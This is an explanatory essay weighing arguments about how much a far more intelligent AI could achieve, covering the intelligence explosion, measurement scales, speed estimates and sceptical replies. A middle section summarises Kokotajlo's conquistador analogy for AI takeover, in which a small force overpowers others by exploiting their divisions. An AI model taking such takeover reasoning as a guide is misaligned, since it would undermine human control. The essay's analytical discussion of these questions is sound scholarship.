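# How much could a far more intelligent agent accomplish? The arguments for and against limits

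## What "far more intelligent" means, and the two questions it raises

A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. In this debate, intelligence usually means the ability to learn, predict and find effective actions across many kinds of task, so a program that can only play chess does not count, even if it beats everyone. Researchers and philosophers have disagreed for sixty years about what a superintelligence could accomplish. Some expect it to transform science and industry quickly, while others expect it to meet limits early, either in intelligence itself or in the world it acts on.

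Much of the disagreement goes back to one paragraph by I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

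Good (1962) had earlier described the idea in terms of cost. Suppose engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected explosive progress in science to follow, including huge advances in medicine.

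Good's argument assumes, without saying so, that a better designer will produce a machine that is better by enough to keep the process going. The philosopher David Chalmers later named this the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems an agent can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treats the size of the resulting increase as an open quantitative problem.

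### Two separate questions

Good's argument combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that intelligence can keep rising well past the human level. The second is that a rise in intelligence produces results, such as cures, inventions and power. These claims raise two questions. How far can intelligence rise, and what would a given rise achieve? The answer to the second question is usually called the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent achieves when its intelligence rises and all else stays fixed.

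Intelligence might increase greatly and change little. Yudkowsky describes a world like this, the "intelligence fizzle", without endorsing it. Engineers there build minds as good as the mathematician John von Neumann's, but earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Millions of artificial von Neumanns do only logarithmically more work than one, and nobody finds them worth the cost.

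The reverse could happen too. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. If that trend held, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. The machines in this scenario get no smarter, but cognitive work of today's quality becomes cheap, and Genewein and colleagues compare the likely effects to those of mechanical industrialisation. Similarly, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that many economic models of AI research describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of artificial workers grows rapidly but each worker's intelligence stays the same.

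These two questions are easily confused with a third, which is how quickly AI could become more capable. AI that improves slowly can eventually become as capable as AI that improves quickly. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala asks how much more capable than humans AI could become and, separately, how much time and resources it would need to get there.

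Obstacles also differ in kind. Returns diminish when each further unit of input yields less than the one before, as when the first hour of revision for an exam raises the mark more than the tenth. A ceiling is a level that no further improvement can pass. In noughts and crosses, for example, even the most intelligent player can do no better than draw against someone who has learned to play perfectly. A bottleneck is a slow or scarce input that limits output even when other inputs are plentiful, as when a bakery hires six more bakers but still has only one oven.

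Diminishing returns don't necessarily imply a ceiling, though people often treat them as if they did. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink at every step, yet their sum eventually passes any number, whereas the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never passes 2. A bottleneck differs from both diminishing returns and a ceiling because it lasts only until someone removes it, as when a bakery limited by its one oven buys a second.

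Ord lists several ceilings at which a rise in machine intelligence might stop: the limits of any possible reasoner, the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, a shortage of training data, or an even earlier point set by some weakness in the AI that started the process. Ord thinks writers who assume that self-improvement would continue all the way to perfect rationality have ignored most of these possibilities.

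### Faster, more numerous, better

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished three forms superhuman intelligence could take, based on speed, number and quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares these to the ways a baker can improve: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

Speed is the easiest to picture. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at most about 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky infers that the same thinking should be physically possible a million times faster. A year of thought would then take 31 seconds, and the time between Socrates' birth and Turing's death would pass in about 21 hours. How much this would help depends on the work. Pure mathematicians are held up mostly by their own thinking, but astronomers have to wait for telescopes,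 and Yudkowsky remarks that thinking twice as fast might only frustrate them more.

Number means running many copies. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system's owner can copy both its code and its accumulated memory, which no one can do with a trained human expert. Copies help most when a task splits into parts. They help less with a search for a single fact. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, ten people searching the internet at once would find a fact only a little sooner than one person would, while one person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner.

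Yudkowsky's example of many minds working together is a chess game that Garry Kasparov played in 1999 against "the World". More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. The team played far above the level of its best individual members, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky reads the result as a sign that human groups combine their abilities badly, since members could not copy a skill or a half-finished analysis into each other's heads, as AI systems might. However, this is only one game, and Yudkowsky concedes that the evidence is substantially weaker because Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions during it.

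Quality is the hardest of the three to define. A mind of higher quality does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, whether or not it is faster. Bostrom illustrates this with animals that never acquire human abilities, even when humans train them intensively. Sotala describes such a mind more precisely, as one that would be better than people at using small amounts of sense data to learn which of its actions will further its goals.

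According to Bostrom, these forms can lead to one another. Very fast minds, for example, would have time to invent better minds. But a limit on one form need not apply to the others, so speed and number could keep growing even if quality reached a ceiling. Some definitions combine all of them. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

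### Why intelligence has no agreed unit

"Twice as long" has a clear meaning because two equal rods laid end to end make a rod of double the length. Nobody knows a comparable way to combine minds that would give "twice as intelligent" a clear meaning. Ord separates two difficulties. The first is that people disagree about what intelligence is. Many researchers measure it by the tasks a system can do, while François Chollet, an AI researcher, measures it by how efficiently a system acquires new abilities. The second is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not show how much more intelligent one system is than another.

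Chess shows how much hangs on the choice of numbers. Players have Elo ratings, and a program's rating may climb by a steady amount each year, which looks like linear progress. Underneath the ratings lies a simpler quantity, a strength for each player, such that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Elo is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Setting draws aside, the same progress against an opponent who never improves looks like this:

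| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The Elo column rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won levels off just below 100%. Ord concludes that one could equally well describe progress in computer chess as linear or exponential.

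The same ambiguity affects claims about diminishing returns. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power, given to an unchanged chess program, seems to bring only linear gains in Elo. Each doubling adds the same number of points, so each extra processor adds fewer than the last. But each doubling also multiplies the program's odds of winning by a fixed factor. If a doubling were worth about 120 points, that factor would be two, so the odds would grow in proportion to computing power, and switching from Elo to odds would be enough to make the diminishing returns disappear.

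Ord's other example concerns reliability. If a system goes from getting 99% of its tasks right to 99.99%, its accuracy rises by less than one percentage point. But it now fails once in 10,000 tasks instead of once in 100, so the average time between failures has grown a hundredfold. Changing the scale can even add or remove a ceiling, since accuracy stops at 100% while the time between failures can grow without limit. Ord warns that this affects a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research group METR, which rates systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, in hours of human work. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on that kind of task but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

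Which scale matters depends on what the system is for. If a person checks every answer, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.99% is a convenience. But if a job takes a thousand steps in a row and any single error ruins it, the same gain of about one percentage point raises the chance of finishing from about 1 in 23,000 to 9 in 10, assuming errors are independent.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence, which they defined as an agent's average performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks. Genewein and colleagues use this measure to guide their thinking but do not apply it literally. The maximum score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly. Because there is a maximum, no agent can score a thousand times as high as one that already scores more than a thousandth of it.

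### "A thousand times smarter"

People use such multiples freely in public predictions. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the technology group SoftBank, forecast that a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*). By 2024 he was speaking of a superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than a human (Daniel, 2024, *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial superintelligence*).

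Son's earlier figure is meaningless if taken literally. The average IQ is set at 100, so the computer would score 100,000. But an IQ score expresses a person's rank within a population, and the top rank among eight billion people corresponds to a score of roughly 195, so a score of 100,000 doesn't correspond to any rank.

The phrase can have a definite meaning if the speaker gives it one. A machine might think a thousand times as fast as a person, run as a thousand copies, make a thousandth of the errors or win at odds of a thousand to one. Each of these machines would affect the world differently, so we can't infer anything about a machine's power from the number unless the task and unit are specified. Minds far beyond ours may still be possible even without a unit, since "better at nearly everything" requires only a ranking. Yudkowsky is relaxed about definitions for a similar reason. He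 thinks it hardly matters whether anyone calls something intelligent if it can build a structure that encloses a star.

### Who holds which view

Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think machine intelligence could far exceed the human level and bring enormous power. The economist Robin Hanson, as Yudkowsky understands him, expects the whole economy to accelerate gradually, with no single system pulling away. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, but that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could sustain accelerating growth, and Ord expects any intelligence explosion to level off at some point. Chollet regards intelligence as a ratio with an optimum, which leaves limited room above clever humans. Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence think the world is too unpredictable for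 intelligence to keep bringing benefits as it increases. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be a "normal technology", with effects on the scale of the internet's.

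## The case from human achievement: small differences in minds, large differences in power

Most people who expect a superintelligence to be enormously powerful begin their argument with humans. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens by comparing humans, who have better brains, with other animals, which are stronger and better armed. Yudkowsky develops the comparison at more length in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He imagines an observer five million years ago trying to guess which animal would one day set off nuclear explosions. The observer would not have picked the ancestors of humans, which were soft and had no claws, armour or venom. Their fingers were too weak to break a tree and far too big to edit DNA, and their bodies could not get hot enough to melt metal. The observer would have gone wrong by considering only what their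 bodies could do and ignoring the indirect routes their brains could find, such as fires, furnaces and tools for making other tools.

Yudkowsky argues that a single ability lies behind all these feats: "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire." He thinks people underrate intelligence because it sounds wrong to promise things as different as cures for cancer and ageing and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from a single source.

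The full argument, as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares make it, goes roughly like this:

1. Humans have reshaped the planet and chimpanzees have not, because humans have more capable minds.
2. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's.
3. Biology holds human brains back. The skull has to fit through the birth canal, the brain already uses a fifth of the body's energy, and neurons are slow.
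4. Machines do not share these restrictions, so minds far more capable than ours are possible.
5. A modest difference between brains led to a vast difference in power. The difference between machines and humans could be much larger, so it should lead to another vast difference in power.

The claims about biology and machines concern how far intelligence can rise, not what a rise would achieve. On the second question, the argument depends almost entirely on the comparison with chimpanzees.

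### How small is the difference?

Human brains are about three times as large as those of living great apes, according to Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special*. Yudkowsky puts the ratio to chimpanzees at about four, but he attributes most of the difference in mental ability to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information, rather than to size. He argues that if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner, since organs can change size quickly when selection favours it.

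Nobody has measured how much the algorithms differ, which complicates the argument. "A small difference in minds" therefore means a small difference in brain size. Perhaps modest physical changes produced an enormous rise in intelligence, in which case intelligence is easy to raise. Or perhaps they produced a modest rise in intelligence that brought enormous power, in which case the returns to intelligence are high. Either possibility would support the argument, but the same evidence can't establish both.

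Yudkowsky has better evidence in the brain's energy use. Suppose a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking on 19% of its body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, the species would keep the energy saving and evolve a smaller brain. Human ancestors' brains instead grew as they became more efficient, so extra thinking must have kept improving survival and reproduction enough to justify the energy it used. Later improvements also did not take far longer than earlier ones. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although Yudkowsky admits that this comparison is heavily oversimplified.

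But the trend may not have continued to the present. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now, and Yudkowsky concludes that selection for bigger brains has not been strong in very recent human evolution. The number of offspring is also a poor measure of power over the world. John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's usual example of extreme intelligence, had one child.

### Room above the human level

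MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) uses the birth canal to show how accidental the limits on human brains are. The canal limits the size of a baby's head, and it can widen only so far before it interferes with walking upright. Engineers who want ten times as much computing power for an AI can sometimes just connect ten times as many chips. Head size may be a weaker constraint than this suggests because, as Yudkowsky notes, some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived the birth. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes research suggesting that brains would also soon run into physical limits if they had more neurons or faster signals between them. These limits apply to neurons, and chips face different ones.

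A stronger reason to expect that minds could be more intelligent than ours is that the human brain is badly suited to much of the work people now give it. Yudkowsky finds it extraordinary that people can play chess with a visual system that evolved to pick out tigers, and he notes that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us* calls the human level a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" and denies that it is a natural plateau. This is the most secure part of the argument, because evolution has worked on general intelligence only briefly and under tight biological constraints, and it would be a strange coincidence if the result were close to the best possible design.

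### The 10,000-fold speed estimate

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares estimate how much faster than humans a machine could think. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times, so the transistor is ten million times faster. But a single switch does much less than a single firing of a neuron, so they allow a thousand switches, one after another, for each firing. That reduces the advantage to a factor of 10,000. At that speed, a machine would get through a year of human thinking in 53 minutes and a century in under four days.

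If a calculation splits into parts, more transistors can do the parts at the same time, so its speed is limited by the longest chain of steps that have to wait for each other. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row, even if billions of neurons take part. Computers can run far longer chains. Yudkowsky calculates that a conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about a trillion remarks. An ordinary processor from 2013 could carry out a hundred trillion operations in a row in a day.

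Yudkowsky and Soares explain how they arrived at their guess of a thousand switches. The crudest model of a brain treats each neuron as either firing or not firing, and uses hard-wired circuits to work out which neurons fire next. It would run at transistor speed, but it probably couldn't do a brain's work, because real spikes rise and fall at different rates and a hard-wired circuit can't learn. So they make assumptions they consider generous to the brain: hundreds of transistors represent each neuron's state, and 999 interactions along a spike's path alter its strength, each affecting the next, with no shortcut available.

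They leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires in the first place. Scientists have not agreed on how many steps it would take, although Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed a chain of well over a thousand. The same arithmetic with other values shows how much depends on this:

| Switches in a row for each spike | Speed compared with a human | Time for a year of human thinking |
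|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 times | 3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10,000 times | 53 minutes |
| 100,000 | 100 times | 3.7 days |
| 10,000,000 | the same | 1 year |

If the missing computation took another thousand switches, the factor would fall to 5,000. The advantage would disappear only if that computation took nearly ten million. The estimate is therefore fairly robust, but it covers only how fast existing transistors could run human-style thinking if someone knew how to build the right circuit. It leaves out the number of chips, their cost, their energy use and the time signals take to travel between them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as a bound on what physics allows and do not predict that any particular system will run at this speed.

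The estimate also leaves out the quality of thinking. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that humans who merely thought faster would not be superintelligences, and that the dominant species is not the one with the fastest neurons. He expects larger or faster minds to achieve more than a larger number of minds would, and better-designed minds to achieve the most. He argues that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output.

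### The air conditioner and the conquistadors

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky illustrates a gap in ability by imagining that someone showed a person in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, releases that heat outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which makes it colder than the room. Nobody in 1517 knew how temperature depends on pressure, so the person could study the design without recognising it as a way to cool a house. Yudkowsky uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases like this, where a strategy relies on laws that an observer doesn't know and the observer therefore can't identify it as a solution before seeing it work. He thinks that a similar but much larger gap separates humans from chimpanzees, and he expects superintelligences to have strategies that we would fail to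 recognise in the same way.

However, people in 1517 had essentially the same brains as people in 2017, but less knowledge. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2013 that what separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first is mostly time, during which each discovery could build on earlier ones. The example supports the claim that the world contains useful strategies we wouldn't recognise, but it doesn't show that a more intelligent agent would find them without centuries of accumulated experiments. How much such an agent could infer from little data is a separate dispute.

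Yudkowsky and Soares cite the conquistadors as evidence that groups with relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning can dominate others, even without any notable difference in brains. They add that small advantages can compound extremely quickly.

AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) details the history in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and brought down an empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, sometimes from opponents with more cannons.

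In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues against the common assumption that an AI starting out in a laboratory with very little money would need godlike intelligence or technology to overpower the rest of the world, since the conquistadors had neither. He also doubts that their weapons explain their success. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the conquistadors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests.

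The Spanish also had a lot of help. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, about 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, making up about 1% of their own side. Smallpox had already swept through the region, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. When readers objected that disease explained much of the outcome, Kokotajlo at first restricted his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the restriction after reading three long histories. Afonso's campaign supports the unrestricted conclusion because it involved neither plague nor civil war, but Afonso was capturing ports, not trying to conquer whole empires.

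Kokotajlo is right that these cases prove nothing about AI, though they make it more plausible that a small force with a moderate advantage can win by exploiting divisions among its opponents. But the advantage came from experience, equipment and circumstances, so we can learn little from the cases about what extra intelligence would have added.

### Is the human range a sliver?

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end. The village idiot and Einstein are close together, and the line continues far to the right. People usually picture a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other.

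People conclude from this picture that there is a great deal of room above Einstein, and that AI will cross the human range almost as soon as it reaches it. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex illustrates the second conclusion by saying that, for all we know, AI could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

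Alexander found this convincing until he saw data collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. For the board game Go, the length of time depends on the starting point. MIRI counts about a year from when programs had never won a match against even the weakest professional to when they never lost to the strongest. Alexander's account begins in 1997, when the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. Programs took nearly twenty more years to beat a world champion.

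Alexander considers several explanations for why AI took decades to cross the supposedly narrow range of human ability. The one that seems to fit the data best is that the range is wide after all. On an imaginary "zoological IQ", a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Two other explanations don't satisfy him. One is that brains may play chess very inefficiently, so that bad players use hardly any of the brain's real capacity. He compares this to a child who is allowed to use a powerful computer only for Minecraft, and so has to build her calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The other is that programs may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and so land somewhere in the human range on average.

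Brain measurements give this idea some support. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. Chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500, so the gap between the largest chimpanzee brain and the smallest human brain in the sample (550) was wider than the whole range among the men (450). Alexander also looks at the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). The "sliver" therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, and any claim that a machine is "a thousand times smarter" has the same problem.

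A wide range of human intelligence would not necessarily mean that AI will meet limits early. Alexander reasons that if evolution took our ancestors so far beyond other apes in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. AI might then take longer to get past Einstein but go much further afterwards.

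Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, raises another objection to the sliver argument, using an analogy with rocket cars that look almost identical, although some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others can barely crawl. The slow ones may just have broken fuel tanks, which take an afternoon to mend, whereas getting from the first cars to rocket cars took about two centuries of design. So if someone builds a first car from scratch and it eventually matches the slowest rocket car, it may not soon match the fastest.

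Human brains may differ in the same way. New harmful mutations keep appearing and natural selection keeps removing them, which leaves a spread of ability however hard it is to design a better brain. If these mutations explain most of the variation, the village idiot and Einstein have the same design with different numbers of faults, and we can infer little from their similarity about how easily engineers could get from one level to the other. Grace gives the extreme case, that a dead brain can closely resemble a live one.

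So the picture can't support a forecast of sudden progress, although minds far more intelligent than Einstein's may be possible. Grace agreed, in a reply to a reader, that AI far beyond human abilities is likely.

### One comparison, and perhaps one threshold

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a single case, and other species don't fit the pattern well. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay, points out that chimpanzees don't dominate the lions and leopards they live alongside, and are quite often killed by them. Its author knows of no general rule by which the smartest animal in an area controls the others. Power therefore doesn't seem to rise smoothly with intelligence. Something may have changed at roughly the human level, and many people think it was the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations. If humans became powerful by crossing a threshold,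 a further rise in intelligence might not bring another gain in power as large as the first.

Yudkowsky discusses a version of this objection about generality. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so no superintelligences exist. The idea resembles the real result that a simple universal machine can simulate any other computer, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that simulating something is not the same as understanding it. An immortal person who could never grasp linear algebra might simulate von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape and still not understand it.

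He accepts that humans have crossed important thresholds. But he doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way past them, when it could as easily be 10% or 0.03%, and he doubts even more that no thresholds lie ahead. *Are human brains universal* expresses the opposite intuition, that the gap between AI and humans might be smaller than the gap between humans and chimpanzees. A superhuman AI might quickly solve problems that would take human researchers centuries, but chimpanzees will never do physics at all. Neither side has much evidence about thresholds that nobody has crossed. Even the smaller gap could matter enormously, since a rival with centuries of extra research would be very hard to compete with.

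### What kind of inference this is

Human achievement can serve as an existence proof, an analogy or a trend, and these differ a good deal in strength.

Human achievement proves that matter can do whatever human brains do, because brains are physical objects. Yudkowsky adds that von Neumann was far more than twice as productive a scientist as the average person of his time, apparently without a brain twice the average size, so large differences in output don't require large differences in hardware. But no human example can prove that minds far beyond the best human are possible. That conclusion needs separate arguments about hardware and design, some of which, such as the speed estimate, would hold even if the comparison with chimpanzees were worthless.

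The analogy is that a superintelligence would be to us what we are to chimpanzees. It gives us reason to expect strategies we can't foresee and to distrust any list of things a superintelligence could never do. But we can't use it to estimate how large the gap in power would be, because an analogy carries over only if the same cause is at work in both cases, and people still disagree about whether better brains or accumulated culture made humans powerful.

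The trend is the weakest of these, since it comes from one lineage on one planet. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines a further reason for caution, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that evolution was not selecting the ancestors of humans for their ability to build up culture and technology, so that ability could increase suddenly once it happened to arise. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so they should make the easy improvements along the way. If Christiano is right, the jump from chimpanzees to humans is poor evidence that AI will make a similar jump. But his objection concerns how suddenly AI would gain power, and steady progress could still take it just as far above the human level.

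## The objection that the argument rests on thought experiments and stretched trends

Many sceptics accept that machines could one day be more intelligent than people, but deny that anyone has shown that machines will improve themselves fast enough, and for long enough, to leave people far behind. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this case in the most detail. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he criticises the view that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. Defenders of this view call the resulting break in human history a singularity. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but he doubts the view's assumptions about growth.

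Those assumptions are strong. A thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, but twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. Many defenders expect even faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence increases a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls these claims extraordinary, meaning that they are improbable before anyone looks at the evidence. Defenders therefore need very strong evidence. They can't just show that such growth is physically possible, or that nothing we know rules it out.

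The starting probability matters a great deal. Suppose evidence turns up that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Someone who had given the hypothesis a 10% chance should now think it slightly more likely than not, while someone who had given it a 0.1% chance should still put it at only about 1%. So the strength of the argument depends on whether Thorstad is right to start with a low probability.

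Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt such growth, besides its rarity. Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Physical resources run out. One slow component can hold back a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Finally, enormous increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in performance. Thorstad cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

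The claim about performance is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the choice of scale. Thorstad invites defenders to name a measure that grows exponentially, and the odds of winning at chess would qualify. But he also asks them to explain why an AI that doubles its score on that measure should become twice as good at designing AI, or gain great power over the world. This is a fair demand, because few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, even though the number of transistors on the best chips grew by about that factor, from 3,500 to 114 billion.

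### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph about machines that design better machines into a formal argument. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If so, there will soon be superintelligence, which Chalmers takes to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

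Each step holds only if there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's term for obstacles such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine. He allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, a much slower timetable than Bostrom's.

The step to superintelligence depends on the proportionality thesis, Good's unstated assumption that better designers build proportionately better machines. If each machine could design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. But the gains might shrink. Chalmers considers a series in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, so the total improvement would never exceed about 21%.

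Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but gives two reasons to doubt that they would stop the process. A 10% rise in intelligence might lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10%. He also suggests that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. And he points out that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of AI, over enough generations to reach superintelligence.

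Even if this is right, it mainly answers how far intelligence can rise. Chalmers recognises that an ability may improve itself without improving others. AI systems might become ever better at programming, for example, without becoming much better at solving scientific problems, waging war or making peace. He suspects that enough abilities would improve together to make the intelligence explosion interesting, but says it is an open question how closely they are connected.

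### Thorstad's answer

Thorstad objects that the example of Turing is a single observation from one moment. Sceptics can agree that the proportionality thesis held in the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. They doubt that it would keep holding through many rounds of self-improvement, and a single early case can't show that it would.

Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could avoid this by talking only about design ability, but the example would still fail, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. It is also not obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, since his achievements could equally be evidence that he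 was far better.

These criticisms defeat the example but don't show that the thesis is false. Gains might start to shrink after three generations or after three hundred, and Thorstad cannot tell which. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries on his first paper, Chalmers had already conceded that he has no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible, and that the success of his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis.

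Thorstad finds a similar gap in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that an AI could improve quickly by absorbing the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the library and that it has advanced us only to a limited extent. This reply is a little hasty, because no single person has read more than a tiny part of the library. But Thorstad is right that the example gives no reason to expect the AI to keep improving after it has finished reading.

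His objection is stronger against Bostrom's use of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Bostrom cites it to support a model in which AI doubles in ability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the research effort needed for each doubling of transistors grew about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so a steady trend doesn't show that effort was constant.

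### Why early growth doesn't reveal a ceiling

Thorstad's more general point is that many things grow rapidly for a while and then level off. Suppose that two quantities both start at 1. The first doubles every year without limit. The second nearly doubles each year to begin with, but slows down as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000. (It follows a logistic curve, so after *t* years it equals 1,000 divided by 1 + 999 × 2<sup>−*t*</sup>.)

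| Years | Doubles every year | Levels off at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the quantities differ by only 3%, and few measurements of anything as complicated as intelligence are that precise. Someone whose measurements were typically off by 7% would struggle to tell them apart until about the seventh year. With a higher ceiling, the difference would take longer to detect. If the second quantity levelled off at a million, the two would still be within about 3% of each other after fifteen years.

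We can't tell from a record of rapid growth whether there is a ceiling, or how high it is. The record also doesn't show that growth is about to end. To judge whether growth will continue or level off, we need to know what is causing it and what could stop it.

### The population forecast for 2026

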